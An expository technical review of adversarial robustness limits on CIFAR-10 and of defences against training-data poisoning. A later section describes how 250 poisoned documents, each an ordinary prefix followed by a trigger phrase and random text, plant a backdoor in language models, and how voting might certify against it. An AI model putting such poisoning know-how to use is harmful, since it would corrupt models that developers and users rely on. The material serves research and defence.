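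The result was different when Murray assumed that an attacker controls the weights. Adding a million to every neuron in the last hidden layer and subtracting its effect afterwards changes almost nothing in exact arithmetic, and the Lipschitz constants stay the same. In 32-bit arithmetic, however, such large numbers cause large rounding errors. The altered network still classified 98.33% of handwritten digits correctly, but 24 of its 9,549 certificates were false. On CIFAR-10, 7.9% of the certificates were false.

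LipNeXt trains in bfloat16, a 16-bit format with rounding errors eight times as large as those of the 16-bit format Murray tested. Training in low precision does not have to invalidate the certificates, because the user can restore orthogonality afterwards and run the finished network in 32-bit arithmetic. A full proof must still bound the rounding error over the whole ball around each input. Murray gives such a bound for simpler networks without convolutions or shifts, and it takes milliseconds per input to compute, but LipNeXt's certificates do not yet include one.

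## Image classification on CIFAR-10: proven limits and achieved accuracy

Provably robust classifiers remain far less accurate than ordinary ones. CIFAR-10 is useful for studying why, because researchers have tried almost every method on it. The dataset has 50,000 training and 10,000 test images, and the most common robustness test allows l_infinity changes of up to 8/255.

RobustBench, a public leaderboard, ranks networks by their accuracy under AutoAttack, Croce and Hein's fixed set of four attacks. Its maintainers also accept stronger attacks from outsiders. *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) compares the 98 robust networks that RobustBench lists for this test with ordinary classifiers. The best ordinary classifier labels 99.50% of clean test images correctly, while the robust networks average 87.5%. Some of that difference comes from architecture, since the robust networks average only 7.6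 points below ordinary networks of the same or a similar design.

*MeanSparse* (Amini, Teymoorianfard and colleagues, 2024) reports the current record for accuracy under attack, 75.28%. It modifies a network from *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies* (Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues, 2024) that had reached 73.71%. Before each activation, an added step replaces any value close to its training-set average with that average. This removes small deviations that carry little information about the class but that an attacker can exploit.

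| Classifier | Clean | Under attack | Certified |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best ordinary classifier | 99.50 | – | – |
| MeanSparse | 93.60 | 75.28 | – |
| AD-CERT | 53.69 | 36.69 | 35.84 |
| SortNet | 54.84 | – | 40.39 |

The inserted step has zero gradient near the average, and zero gradients made many earlier defences look stronger than they were. AutoAttack includes an attack that needs no gradients, which offers some protection against this, but 73.71% is still the safer figure.

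The gap between 99.50% and 40.39% is 59 points, and about 35 of them lie between the best accuracy under attack (75.28%) and the best certified accuracy. If the attacks come close to the worst case, a classifier with roughly 75% robust accuracy already exists, but its accuracy has not been proven. The 35 points would then come from the limits of certification methods, not the limits of classifiers: verifiers fail on adversarially trained networks, networks that are easy to verify fit the data poorly, and smoothing loses a factor of √d in its l_infinity radius. A theorem about classifiers or learners might explain the other 24 points, between 75.28% and 99.50%.

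### Distances between the classes

If two images from different classes lie within 2ε of each other, an attacker can turn them into the same image, and no classifier can be robust on both. Yang, Rashtchian and colleagues (2020) measured the distances between CIFAR-10 classes in *A Closer Look at Accuracy vs. Robustness*. In l_infinity distance, the closest two training images from different classes are 0.212 apart, and the closest test and training images from different classes are 0.220 apart. Both distances are more than three times 2ε, which is 0.063.

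They also proved that a robust classifier exists whenever the classes are at least 2r apart. The classifier measures the distance from the input to the nearest member of each class and picks the class with the smallest distance. For an unaltered input, the distance is 0 for the correct class and at least 2r for every other class. Moving the input by less than r changes each distance by less than r, so the correct class stays nearest. For CIFAR-10, r is about 0.106, more than three times the attacker's radius.

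Bhagoji and others had turned the same idea into an exact bound in 2019, using optimal transport, the theory of moving one distribution onto another at the lowest cost. Take two classes with n images each, and match as many images as possible in separate pairs no more than 2ε apart. Every classifier must be wrong about one image in each pair, and some classifier makes no other errors. With M pairs, the lowest possible robust error is therefore

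M / (2n).

On CIFAR-10 at 8/255 there are no such pairs, so the bound is zero. Yang and colleagues note that published transport bounds are also zero at the usual radii.

This evidence is weaker than it looks. An l_infinity distance of 0.212 means only that at least one of the 3,072 colour values differs by 54 steps out of 255. Unrelated photographs nearly always differ that much somewhere, so randomly assigned labels would probably pass the same test, except on near-duplicate pictures. The classifier in the proof also requires every image that can occur and its class. A larger collection could contain closer pairs, although Yang and colleagues argue that such pairs must be rare if none turned up in the test set. The measurements do rule out the simplest explanation of the gap, that the classes in the data set overlap.

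Zhang and Sun reached a much more pessimistic conclusion in 2024. They estimated how often similar inputs belong to different classes, and how much this ambiguity grows when an attacker can change each input. For CIFAR-10, they concluded that certified accuracy cannot exceed 67.49% at the smaller radius of 2/255. AD-CERT reaches 65.08% at that radius, 2.41 percentage points below their limit.

However, any prediction that is robust at 8/255 is also robust at 2/255, and the record network's accuracy under attack at 8/255 is 75.28%. Either the attacks miss adversarial examples for nearly 8% of all test images, or the limit is too low. The second is more likely, since AutoAttack's results for adversarially trained networks have held up well. The limit also depends on an estimate of how the classes overlap in 3,072 dimensions, and 60,000 photographs are very few for making that estimate.

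### Concentration of measure

Another group of theorems derives adversarial examples from geometry alone. Gilmer and others began this work in 2018 by proving that if a classifier errs on even a small share of a high-dimensional sphere, almost every point on the sphere lies close to an error. Shafahi and others proved similar results for inputs spread over a cube. These results follow from concentration of measure, which means that in many dimensions, most of the distribution lies close to any region that isn't extremely improbable.

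Bell-curve noise gives the simplest case. Suppose that every coordinate of the input is independent noise with standard deviation σ, and that the classifier errs on 1% of inputs. The share of inputs within an l_2 distance t of an error is then at least

Φ(t/σ − 2.33),

where Φ is the same function as in randomized smoothing. At a distance of 2.33σ, this is half of all inputs, and at 4.65σ it is 99%. An input with 3,072 coordinates has a typical length of 55σ, so these are small changes.

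The argument gives only a very weak limit for l_infinity changes. A limit that applies to every classifier must also apply to one that errs only when a particular colour value is unusually high. An attacker can raise that value by at most ε, so the share of inputs the attacker can push into the error region is only Φ(ε/σ − 2.33). Colour values in CIFAR-10 have a standard deviation of about 0.25. With ε = 0.031, the share is 1.4%, far below the 25% of test images on which attacks defeat the record network. Correlations between pixels do not affect this result, because the example involves a single colour value.

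Real networks don't err in this way, and most images may well lie close to one of their errors. But that is a property of the networks that geometry doesn't force on every classifier. In 2019, Mahloujifar and others estimated the concentration of real image collections and also found it too weak to explain the errors of the robust networks of the time.

The theorems also assume that each class is spread over much of the input space. Pal, Sulam and Vidal replied in 2023 that natural data may occupy only a tiny part of it. This is plausible for photographs, since random pixels almost never form a recognisable picture. They proved that, under mild conditions, a robust classifier can exist only if at least one class is localized, meaning that most of its probability lies in a region of exponentially small volume. They also gave conditions under which localized classes do have a robust classifier.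 People easily recognise slightly altered photographs, so photographs presumably have the structure that robustness requires.

### Accuracy from fragile features

Even if a robust classifier exists, it may be less accurate on clean images than the best ordinary one. In *Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy* (2018), Tsipras, Santurkar and colleagues constructed a task in which this trade-off is unavoidable. The label y is +1 or −1 with equal probability. The first coordinate equals y with probability 0.95 and −y otherwise. Each of the other d coordinates is drawn from a normal distribution with mean ηy and standard deviation 1, where η = 3/√d.

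One of these weak coordinates alone is almost useless for classification, but their average has the correct sign more than 99% of the time. With d = 3,072, η is only 0.054. An attacker who can change each coordinate by 2η, or 0.108, can move all the means from ηy to −ηy. The weak coordinates then have the same distribution as those of the opposite class, and a classifier that relies on their average is right less than 1% of the time. A classifier that uses only the first coordinate is 95% accurate with or without the attack.

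No classifier gets the best of both. Consider inputs whose first coordinate is +1 while the weak coordinates point to −1. Without an attacker, such an input comes from class −1, in the 5% of cases where the first coordinate is wrong, so an accurate classifier has to answer −1. But an attack on a typical example of class +1 produces inputs with exactly the same distribution. The correct answer is then +1, and these inputs arise from 95% of the examples in that class, 19 times as often. Every correct answer under attack therefore costs errors on clean inputs, and a classifier with clean accuracy 1 − δ has a robust accuracy of at most

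19δ.

A classifier with 99% clean accuracy has at most 19% robust accuracy, and one with 96% clean accuracy has at most 76%. More data doesn't raise these limits, because they apply even to a classifier built with perfect knowledge of the distribution.

This describes CIFAR-10 only if the dataset's robust features are as unreliable as the first coordinate. Yang and colleagues object that the classes in the constructed task overlap once the attacker acts, whereas those in real image datasets are well separated. The benchmark's history also suggests that most of the early trade-off was avoidable, since clean accuracy and accuracy under attack could not both have risen if the first networks had already been at the limit. In 2018 the best adversarially trained network had about 87% clean accuracy and 47% accuracy under attack. By 2024 Bartoldson and colleagues had reached 93.68% and 73.71%.

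Photographs contain fragile features. Prach and Lampert (2024), in *Intriguing Properties of Robust Classification*, projected CIFAR-10 images onto directions in which they hardly vary. Networks still classified the projected images accurately, even though an attacker can easily overwrite such small signals. A robust network cannot rely on these features. For one family of models, *Fundamental questions on robustness and accuracy for classical and quantum learning algorithms* (2026) attributes the trade-off between robustness and accuracy entirely to such features, so the trade-off would disappear if robust features could replace them. Fragile features may account for some of the six points of clean accuracy that the record network lacks. The 2026 paper's theorem gives no number for CIFAR-10, though, because nobody knows how accurate a classifier restricted to robust features could be.

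### The need for more examples

The learner may also have too little data to find the robust features. In *Adversarially Robust Generalization Requires More Data*, Schmidt, Santurkar and colleagues (2018) proved the √d gap in the data needed for robust and ordinary learning, using two Gaussian clouds centred at θ and −θ. Each coordinate of θ is about 1 in size, and the noise in each coordinate has a larger standard deviation σ, of order d^(1/4).

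The learner flips the sign of every example with label −1, then averages all the examples to get the weights w of a linear classifier. With n examples, each weight equals the corresponding coordinate of θ plus noise of size σ/√n. On a clean input, the useful part of the score adds up to about d. The noise in the weights is independent of the noise in the input, so most of their products cancel. A single example is therefore enough for an error below 1%.

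Under attack, the noise in the weights no longer cancels. The attacker can lower the score by ε||w||_1. For small n, this is roughly εdσ/√n, and it stays below d only if n is at least of the order of

ε²σ², which is of the order of ε²√d.

For example, when d = 3,072, σ = 3.7, each coordinate of θ is ±1, and the attacker has ε = 0.5, a classifier learned from one example errs on about 0.01% of clean inputs but about 98% of attacked ones. With ten examples, the error on attacked inputs falls to about 0.02%.

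If θ is itself random, no learner can do better, apart from a factor of log d. After n examples, the best estimate of each coordinate of θ is only about √n/σ in size. When this is smaller than ε, the attacker can subtract the estimate from every coordinate, and the two classes then look the same to anyone who has seen only the training set.

How much extra data robustness requires depends on the type of data. Schmidt and colleagues also studied inputs whose coordinates are all +1 or −1. Linear classifiers again need many more examples to be robust, but rounding each coordinate to the nearer of the two values undoes any change smaller than 1, and one example is then enough. Rounding also greatly reduced the data needed for handwritten digits, whose pixels are mostly black or white, but it does not work for colour photographs.

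Prach and Lampert proved that the gap can even be exponential. In their task, all coordinates but one are random signs, and the label is an arbitrary function of them. The last coordinate is a tiny number with the same sign as the label. This makes ordinary learning trivial, but an attacker can set the coordinate to zero. With 22 random signs, there are about 4.2 million patterns. A learner with 50,000 examples has seen at most 1.2% of them and has to guess on the rest, so its robust accuracy is at most 50.6%. The task resembles the cryptographic ones that make robust learning computationally hard, but here unlimited computing power doesn't help.

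If the inputs are bounded and a classifier with an l_infinity margin of δ exists, a finite number of examples is always enough to learn a robust classifier. The nearest-neighbour rule reaches 99% robust accuracy at half that margin with 37 × (1/δ)^d examples, where d is the number of input dimensions and 1/δ is rounded up. For CIFAR-10 and δ = 0.1, that number has more than 3,000 digits. Real photographs must have much more structure than the worst cases this bound covers, because otherwise nobody could learn to classify them robustly.

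Experiments on CIFAR-10 show a shortage of data. The 2018 network fitted the training images almost perfectly even under attack, but it lost much of this robustness on the test images. Montasser connects this robust overfitting with the proof that minimizing robust errors on the training set can fail. Prach and Lampert found that more training data reliably improved robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 for l_2 changes.

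Most of the progress since 2018 has relied on generated images. Bartoldson and colleagues used 500 million training samples, with seven generated images for every real one. That is 10,000 times the original training set, while √d is only 55. But the image generators were trained on CIFAR-10, so much of the information needed to raise robust accuracy from 47% to 74% was already in its 50,000 photographs, and earlier methods failed to extract it. A lower bound such as Schmidt's applies to every learner, including one that first trains a generator, so such a bound can't have held robust accuracy at 47%. It may still explain part of the remaining gap, but nobody has derived such a bound for photographs.

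### The size of the network

Bubeck and Sellke's law of robustness, from 2021, concerns the number of weights. Suppose that a network with p weights fits n training examples with d coordinates each, and that it fits them better than the noise in their labels should allow. Up to constants and logarithmic factors, its Lipschitz constant is then at least

√(nd/p).

A network needs about n weights to fit n examples, but about nd weights to fit them with a bounded Lipschitz constant, where d is the input dimension. The theorem assumes noisy labels, weights that aren't extremely large, and inputs from a mixture of distributions that each show concentration of measure.

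For the original CIFAR-10 training set, nd is about 154 million. The largest networks in Bartoldson's scaling experiments had 316 million weights, so the law doesn't obviously rule out robustness at current sizes. The comparison is rough, because the constants are unknown and photographs have fewer effective dimensions than colour values. With 500 million generated images, nd rises to 1.5 trillion. But the law applies only to networks that fit all those images with error below the noise level, and a network can learn from data without fitting it that closely.

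The law also concerns the training examples, on which today's networks already do well. Schmidt and colleagues found that adversarially trained networks can fit the training set under attack, and Prach and Lampert found the same for networks with a Lipschitz constant of 1. The networks do worse on new images, as Hu and colleagues saw when they enlarged their Lipschitz networks without adding data. A shortage of weights therefore seems to explain little of the gap on CIFAR-10. It could matter more for larger images, where d is much higher.

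### Forecasts from larger training runs

Bartoldson and colleagues estimated how far larger networks and more data could raise accuracy under attack. They adversarially trained networks with 6 to 316 million weights on 5 to 100 million generated images and fitted the results with the formula

loss = A/N^α + B/D^β + E.

Here N is the number of weights and D the number of images, so the first two terms shrink as the network and the data set grow. The last term, E, is the loss that would remain with unlimited weights and images. In this formula, B and E depend on the quality of the generated images, because poor images limit what a network can learn however many there are. Two other ways of fitting the results led to similar conclusions.

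The formula showed that some earlier work used training computation inefficiently. The previous record network had 267 million weights and 70.69% accuracy under attack. A network with 79 million weights, trained on more data with the same amount of computation, reached 71.59%. When the generated images are good, it is best to increase the size of the network and the data set at about the same rate.

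With a perfect image generator and unlimited scale, the forecast accuracy levels off near 90%. Reaching that level would take about 10^30 arithmetic operations, or 3,000 years on 25,000 of the fastest graphics cards of 2024. The record run used a little over 10^21, so the forecast extrapolates by a factor of about a billion. It also assumes the same type of network and training method. Neither the computation estimate nor the 90% limit is proven, and a better algorithm could change both.

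The leaderboard has changed little since. The step Amini and colleagues added raised the record by 1.57 points without retraining, and Bunzel's list from July 2026 includes no network newer than 2024. This fits the forecast of slow growth, but it may also mean that researchers have turned to other problems.

### What people see in the attacked images

Bartoldson and colleagues also tested whether the limit near 90% is a property of the images. AutoAttack had made their best network fail on 2,629 of the 10,000 test images. Three members of the team tried to classify the attacked versions of these images and got about 64% right on average. If they would also have recognised the 7,371 attacked images that the network classified correctly, their accuracy on the whole test set would be 90.46%, close to the forecast.

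The team judged 727 of the attacked images invalid because they no longer clearly showed their original class. For 39% of these, the network and most of the people chose the same wrong class. One attacked image of a horse, for instance, no longer looked like a horse to the people who saw it. Excluding the invalid images raises the network's accuracy from 73.71% to 79.49% and estimated human accuracy to 96.46%.

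This is consistent with the distances that Yang measured. No photograph of another class in the data set lies near the horse, but the ball around it contains a picture that people would label differently. A classifier that had memorised the test set could still answer "horse" for that picture and score 100%. The limit near 90% applies to classifiers that label pictures as people do, because the benchmark counts such answers as errors when they differ from the original label.

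The human figure could be too low or too high. All three people belonged to the research team, and they did about 25% worse on the attacked images than on the clean versions. This implies that they also got more than a tenth of the clean versions wrong, so some of their errors come from small, unclear photographs rather than the attack. But the attacks targeted the network, and an attacker who could search for each person's weak spots might bring the human score below 90%.

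If 90% is roughly right, about 10 of the 24 points between the record and the best clean accuracy are lost because some of the allowed perturbations change an image's meaning. Better training could recover those points only by teaching a network to disagree with people. The remaining 15 points are a learning problem, most plausibly caused by too little data or by methods that extract too little from it. No known theorem rules out an algorithm that recovers them from the existing 50,000 photographs.

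## Filtering and voting against corrupted training data

An attacker who cannot change a classifier's inputs may still be able to change its training data, for example by publishing web pages that a developer later collects. Researchers call this poisoning. One defence, filtering, removes the examples that together distort what the learner computes, and guarantees a low average error. Another, voting, trains many models on separate parts of the data and combines their predictions by vote, which gives a certificate for each prediction. In this section, η is the share of the training set that the attacker controls, and d is the number of coordinates in an input.

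### The limit for malicious noise

In the malicious noise model, which Leslie Valiant proposed in 1985, the learner requests examples one at a time. With probability η, the attacker supplies the example and may choose any input with any label. The attacker knows the correct classifier and everything the learner has done so far, and has unlimited computing power. Kearns and Li, in *Learning in the Presence of Malicious Errors*, proved that no learner can guarantee an error below ε once η reaches

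ε / (1 + ε).

This holds for almost any class. *Fundamentals for Binary Classification Under Label Noise* (2026) explains that the proof needs only two members of the class that agree at one input, u, and disagree at another, v.

Suppose η is 10%, and a clean input is v with probability 1/9 and u otherwise. Of 1,000 training examples, about 900 are clean, and about 100 of those show v with its correct label. The attacker uses the other 100 to show v with the wrong label. The learner then sees v equally often with each label, just as it would if the other label were correct. More data doesn't help, because the proportions stay the same. Whichever label the learner gives v, it is wrong in one of the two cases, with an error of 1/9. In general, a learner that gives each input a fixed label can't guarantee an error below η/(1 − η).

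With unlimited time, a learner can get close to this limit. Blanc, Huang and colleagues (2025) state in *Is nasty noise actually harder than malicious noise?* that, for every class of finite VC dimension, picking the member that disagrees with the fewest training examples gives an error of order η. The difficulty is again computation. Kearns and Li found a general method that makes any efficient learner slightly tolerant of noise. If the learner needs m clean examples and the noise rate is (ln m)/m, a batch of m examples has no corrupted examples with probability about 1/m. The method therefore runs the learner on many batches and keeps the predictor that does best on further examples. For m = 1,000, it tolerates a noise rate of the order of 0.7%.

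Nasty noise is a stronger attack, in which the attacker sees the whole clean training set and chooses which examples to replace. If v has probability 2η, the attacker can replace half of the examples of v with mislabelled copies, so the best guaranteed error for fixed answers rises to 2η. Blanc and colleagues proved that malicious and nasty noise are essentially equivalent for efficient learners that must work on every distribution. They convert any such learner that tolerates malicious noise into one that tolerates nasty noise at the same rate, with an error about η higher.

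If one-way functions exist, the difference can be arbitrarily large for a learner designed for one known distribution. Chance decides which examples a malicious attacker may replace, so the attacker can't remove particular ones. When an input appears with both labels, the learner can therefore use the fact that the attacker supplied at least one of the two examples. The difference is much smaller for learners that ignore such contradictory pairs. An efficient learner of this kind can be converted into one that tolerates nasty noise at just under half the malicious rate.

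### Why the median fails in many dimensions

Much of the progress on efficient learning from corrupted data began with a simpler problem, estimating an average. Suppose the clean data follow a bell curve with an unknown mean and a standard deviation of 1 in every direction, and an attacker replaces a share η of the points. A single fake point can move the ordinary average as far as the attacker likes. In one dimension, the median solves this problem, with an error of order η.

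In many dimensions, taking the median of each coordinate separately is much less effective. Let d be 10,000 and η be 10%, and suppose the attacker places every fake point 1 above the true mean in each coordinate. Each median is then too high by 0.14. Because this happens in all 10,000 coordinates, the total distance from the true mean is 0.14 × √10,000 = 14. The total error grows like η√d.

The ordinary average of the data is off by 10, and discarding faraway points doesn't help. Each fake point is 100 away from the true mean, but so is a typical clean point, because its 10,000 independent deviations combine to about that length.

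The Tukey median avoids the factor √d by considering the data from every direction, but computing it is NP-hard in general. The same is true of nearly all the classical robust estimators. For decades, statisticians had to choose between robust estimators and ones they could compute.

### Filtering by variance

In *Robust Estimators in High Dimensions without the Computational Intractability*, Diakonikolas, Kamath and colleagues (2016) showed that this choice is unnecessary if the clean data come from a well-behaved distribution. Lai, Rao and Vempala independently found another efficient method, whose error has an extra factor of √(log d).

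The learner doesn't have to recognise every fake point, because fake points scattered in random directions mostly cancel out. To move the average, they must lie in the same direction from the true mean, which increases the variance in that direction. In the example, the fake points are 100 units from the true mean along the diagonal, where clean points have a standard deviation of 1, so the variance along the diagonal is about 900 instead of 1.

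More generally, to shift the average by s, a share η of fake points must lie about s/η away on average in some direction. They then add at least about

η × (s/η)² = s²/η

to the variance in that direction. With η = 10%, a shift of 1 adds about 10. The algorithm looks for this excess and removes its source.

1. Find the direction v in which the remaining data have the largest variance. This is a standard calculation, the top eigenvector of the covariance matrix.
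2. If the variance along v is close to 1, output the average of the remaining data.
3. Otherwise, measure how far each point lies from the average along v. Find a distance t beyond which there are several times as many points as a bell curve would have.
4. Delete the points beyond t and go back to step 1.

The algorithm also deletes some clean points, but not many. *Recent Advances in Algorithmic High-Dimensional Robust Statistics* (Diakonikolas and Kane, 2019) presents a version in which fewer than a third of the points deleted in any round are clean, so over the whole run the algorithm deletes less than one clean point for every two fake ones.

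A suitable t exists whenever the variance is too large. If there were none, the fake points would have to hide among the clean points in the tails of the bell curve. A share η of points can hide there only up to a distance of order √(log(1/η)), so they add at most about η log(1/η) to the variance. When the algorithm stops, the excess is no larger than this, apart from constants. Setting s²/η equal to η log(1/η) gives an error of order

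η √(log(1/η)),

which doesn't depend on d. In the example, this is about 0.15 if the hidden constant is 1, compared with 14 for the coordinate-wise median. The number of points needed is of the order of d/η², or a million here.

No estimator can do much better. If the means of two bell curves are a distance of order η apart, an attacker can add fake points to each so that the two mixtures are identical. That leaves a gap of √(log(1/η)). Statistical query algorithms need more than polynomial time to close that gap when the attacker can both delete and add points.

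Any guarantee also requires some assumption about the clean data. If 5% of customers account for nearly all spending, an attacker who can replace 5% of the records can remove all of those customers from the data. When the only assumption is that the standard deviation is at most σ in every direction, a randomized filter achieves an error of order σ√η, which is the best possible.

Diakonikolas, Li and colleagues (2017), in *Being Robust (in High Dimensions) Can Be Practical*, found that a direct implementation of the original algorithm often removed no outliers, because its thresholds were too conservative. They tuned the thresholds on data and tested the filter in hundreds of dimensions. Its error was almost the same as that from random sampling alone, while the errors of earlier methods grew with the dimension d. They also applied a version of the filter to a genetic data set whose two main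 directions of variation reproduce a map of Europe. A few corrupted samples made the map unrecognisable, and filtering restored it.

### From averages to classifiers

Each step of gradient descent averages the gradients of many training examples, and replacing this average with a filter's robust average can make training robust too. But d is then the number of weights, and even the more favourable bound, of order d/η for data of limited variance, requires about a billion examples for a network with ten million weights and η = 1%.

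Klivans, Stavropoulos and colleagues (2025), in *The Power of Iterative Filtering for Supervised Learning with (Heavy) Contamination*, filter the inputs before learning a classifier. They assume that the clean inputs come from a known distribution, such as a bell curve, and that a low-degree polynomial approximates the correct classifier. The standard method of fitting the polynomial with the smallest average absolute error works if only the labels are wrong, but if an attacker can also change inputs, one fake point can ruin the fit, because polynomials take very large values far from the origin.

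The filter prevents this without knowing the right polynomial p. Since labels are +1 or −1, p² is close to 1 on most clean inputs. The filter deletes points until every low-degree polynomial that is small on average under the known distribution is also small on average over the remaining data. Because this applies to p² − 1, p can be large on only a few remaining points, and the other fake points do about as much harm as wrong labels would. The classifier's error is at most 2η plus a small constant, which matches the limit for nasty noise.

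Before this result, researchers widely believed that approximation by low-degree polynomials protected only against wrong labels. For an intersection of k halfspaces, when the data follow a Gaussian distribution, the running time is d^O(log k), the same as the best known bound for wrong labels alone. This is polynomial in d when k is fixed, but still slow for large inputs.

Klivans and colleagues also let the attacker add more fake examples than there are clean ones. The guaranteed error is about the number of mistakes the best classifier in the class makes on the whole data set, divided by the number of clean examples. With 1,000 clean and 3,000 fake examples, 40 such mistakes give a guaranteed error of about 4%. In general, no learner can improve this by more than a factor of two, because it can't tell which examples are clean. The guarantee is therefore useful only if the fake examples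 mostly agree with some classifier in the class. The guarantee also requires a stronger kind of approximation, with one polynomial above the correct classifier and another below it.

### Certificates from a vote

An average error of 2η doesn't protect any particular input. An attacker might add ten mislabelled pictures of one person and change only how the classifier treats that person. *Deep Partition Aggregation* (Levine and Feizi, 2020) gave the first certificates for individual predictions against arbitrary insertions and deletions of training examples.

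1. Compute a number from each training example, called a hash, and use the remainder after division by k to assign the example to one of k parts. For images, the hash is simply the sum of the pixel values.
2. Train one model on each part. Sort the examples and fix the random seed first, so that the same part always produces the same model.
3. For a new input, output the class with the most votes. Break ties in favour of the class with the lower number.

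The hash of an example depends on nothing but the example itself. Inserting or deleting an example therefore changes only one part and at most one vote. If ρ examples change, the leading class A keeps at least n_A − ρ votes, and a rival B has at most n_B + ρ. The prediction is safe as long as A still has more votes, or as many votes and the lower number. The certificate therefore covers

ρ = (n_A − n_B − t) / 2, rounded down,

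where t is 0 if A wins a tie with B and 1 if it loses. When there are several rivals, the smallest result counts.

Suppose 50 models give 30 votes to "ship", 14 to "lorry" and the other six to various other classes. Eight poisoned examples can at worst tie the vote at 22 each. If "ship" has the lower class number, it wins the tie, and the certificate covers eight examples. Otherwise it covers seven. Altering an existing example counts as a deletion plus an insertion, because the altered version may belong to a different part.

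The user doesn't need the clean data. If an attacker inserted at most ρ examples, the clean training set differs from the poisoned one by at most ρ examples, so a model trained on the clean set would make the same prediction.

The table gives Levine and Feizi's results on CIFAR-10. The last column is the number of changes against which at least half of the test images are both certified and correctly classified.

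| Attacker may change | Models | Accuracy of one model | Accuracy of the vote | Changes covered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whole examples | 50 | 56.39% | 70.16% | 9 |
| Whole examples | 250 | 35.17% | 55.65% | 5 |
| Whole examples | 1,000 | 23.20% | 44.52% | – |
| Labels only | 50 | 89.06% | 90.89% | 25 |
| Labels only | 250 | 86.25% | 90.33% | 124 |
| Labels only | 1,000 | 75.83% | 89.02% | 392 |

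Nine examples are 0.018% of the training set. A certificate can't exceed k/2, so larger certificates need more models, which leaves fewer training images for each. With 50 models, each trains on about 1,000 images, and with 1,000 models, on only 50. Handwritten digits are easier to learn from small samples. On them, a vote of 3,000 models trained on about 20 images each was 93% accurate and covered 509 insertions or deletions for half of the test images. Training takes little compute because each image is used to train only one model. The 50 CIFAR-10 models took about 75 minutes in total on one graphics card, but every prediction requires running all of them.

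The certificates are much larger when the attacker can change only labels. All the models can then share features learned from the full set of images without using the labels, and each model needs only a few labels to match those features to classes. In an extreme example, telling the digits 1 and 7 apart, the images fall into two clusters, and each training image's label counts as one vote on which cluster is which digit. This classifier is 95.5% accurate, and every correct prediction is guaranteed to stay correct even if 5,952 of the 13,007 training labels are wrong.

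Adding Gaussian noise to the training set, as randomized smoothing does to inputs, works far less well. The certificate has to cover the total change across all pixels of all training images. On the same two digits, the largest l_2 radius that Weber and others reported in 2020 was 2 pixels for the whole training set.

### How close voting comes to the best possible

Later methods change how the models share the data. Bagging, which Montasser used against altered inputs, also gives poisoning certificates, but they hold only with high probability, and one example can influence many models. *Improved Certified Defenses against Data Poisoning with (Deterministic) Finite Aggregation* (2022) uses each example to train a fixed number of models. For instance, each part of the data might train two of 100 models instead of one of 50. A poisoned example can still affect 2% of the votes, but one of its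 two models may already vote for a class other than the leading one. The leading class then loses fewer votes than the worst case assumes, so the certificate can be larger.

*Lethal Dose Conjecture on Data Poisoning* (2022) proposes a limit for all such methods. Suppose a learner needs at least n clean examples to predict an input accurately. The conjecture is that with N training examples, no method can tolerate more than a constant times N/n poisoned ones. Voting with the most data-efficient learner matches this limit up to a constant factor, because it can divide the data into about N/n parts that are each large enough for accurate prediction. If the conjecture is true, better ways of combining votes can improve the certificates only by a constant factor, and larger gains must come from models that learn from fewer examples.

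The CIFAR-10 results are consistent with this. Training a mediocre model from whole examples takes about a thousand images, so N/n is about 50, and the median certificate is 9. With shared features, 50 labels are enough to train a fairly good model, so N/n is 1,000, and the median certificate is 392. However, this gain depends on trusting the images, and a user who collects them from the web may have no reason to trust them.

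### Could votes protect language models?

Developers train language models on text from the public web, which anyone can add to. In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) at the UK AI Security Institute, Anthropic and the Alan Turing Institute measured how much harmful text an attacker needs to plant a backdoor, which is a behaviour that appears only when the input contains a certain trigger. They trained 72 models with 600 million to 13 billion parameters. Each poisoned document consisted of the beginning of an ordinary document, the trigger phrase and then random text, so that the model would learn to write gibberish after the trigger and behave normally otherwise.

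The attack succeeded at every model size with 250 such documents but failed with 100. The largest models trained on over 20 times as much clean text as the smallest, and 250 documents were 0.00016% of the largest model's training text. Souly and colleagues also found that the number of poisoned examples mattered more than their share when they fine-tuned existing models to comply with harmful requests after a trigger. Further training on clean text weakened a backdoor only slowly.

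A certificate from a vote can in principle cover backdoors, because the guarantee applies to any input the user submits, including one with a trigger. *On Practical Aspects of Aggregation Defenses against Data Poisoning Attacks* (2023) notes that this requires a trigger that would not fool models trained on clean data.

A vote needs at least 500 models to cover 250 inserted documents, and with only 500, all of them must agree. The 13-billion-parameter model trained on 260 billion tokens. Splitting those tokens among 500 models leaves 520 million for each, which by the usual rule of 20 tokens per parameter is enough for only 26 million parameters, and models that small write far worse than the original.

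But the certificate covers a number of documents rather than a percentage of the data, so it becomes more practical as data sets grow. With 15 trillion tokens, each of the 500 models would get 30 billion, enough to train a model with 1.5 billion parameters. If attackers were limited to a few hundred documents, voting would be more promising for the largest data sets than for small ones. However, the experiments show only that 250 documents are enough for one attack, which doesn't rule out attackers using more.

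Voting also works less well for generating text, because the votes split when several words would do equally well. If the models voted on each token in turn, the certificate for a whole answer would be the smallest of its tokens' certificates, and a split vote shrinks that to almost nothing. Voting is better suited to tasks with a few fixed answers, such as deciding whether a request is harmful. A developer could also apply it to fine-tuning alone, by dividing the fine-tuning examples among copies of one base model. That would make the vote much stronger, but the certificate would not cover any poison in the base model's own training data.

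### Removing flaws without finding them

Filtering and voting both assume an honest trainer. Under standard cryptographic assumptions, a malicious trainer can leave flaws in a model that no efficient test can find. In 2024, the cryptographer Shafi Goldwasser and others showed that a user can sometimes remove such flaws without detecting them. The user needs only query access to the model, and the proof relies on a known structure in the correct labels rather than on any property of the model.

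A simple case shows how this works. Suppose that inputs are strings of bits and the correct label f(x) is the parity of some unknown subset of the bits, meaning 1 if an odd number of them are 1 and 0 otherwise. For any string r,

f(x) = f(x ⊕ r) ⊕ f(r),

where ⊕ adds bits and keeps only whether the sum is odd. To classify x, the user picks r at random, asks the model about x ⊕ r and r, and combines the two answers. Each query on its own is a uniformly random string, even if the attacker chose x. If the model is wrong on 5% of all strings, both answers are right with probability at least 90%, wherever the trainer hid the errors. The user repeats this with 51 random strings and takes the majority, which is wrong with probability below one in ten million.

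The user could not easily have learned f without the model, because no known efficient algorithm finds a parity from random examples when 5% of the labels are wrong. The model's answers to chosen queries make the problem easy, even though the user doesn't trust any single answer.

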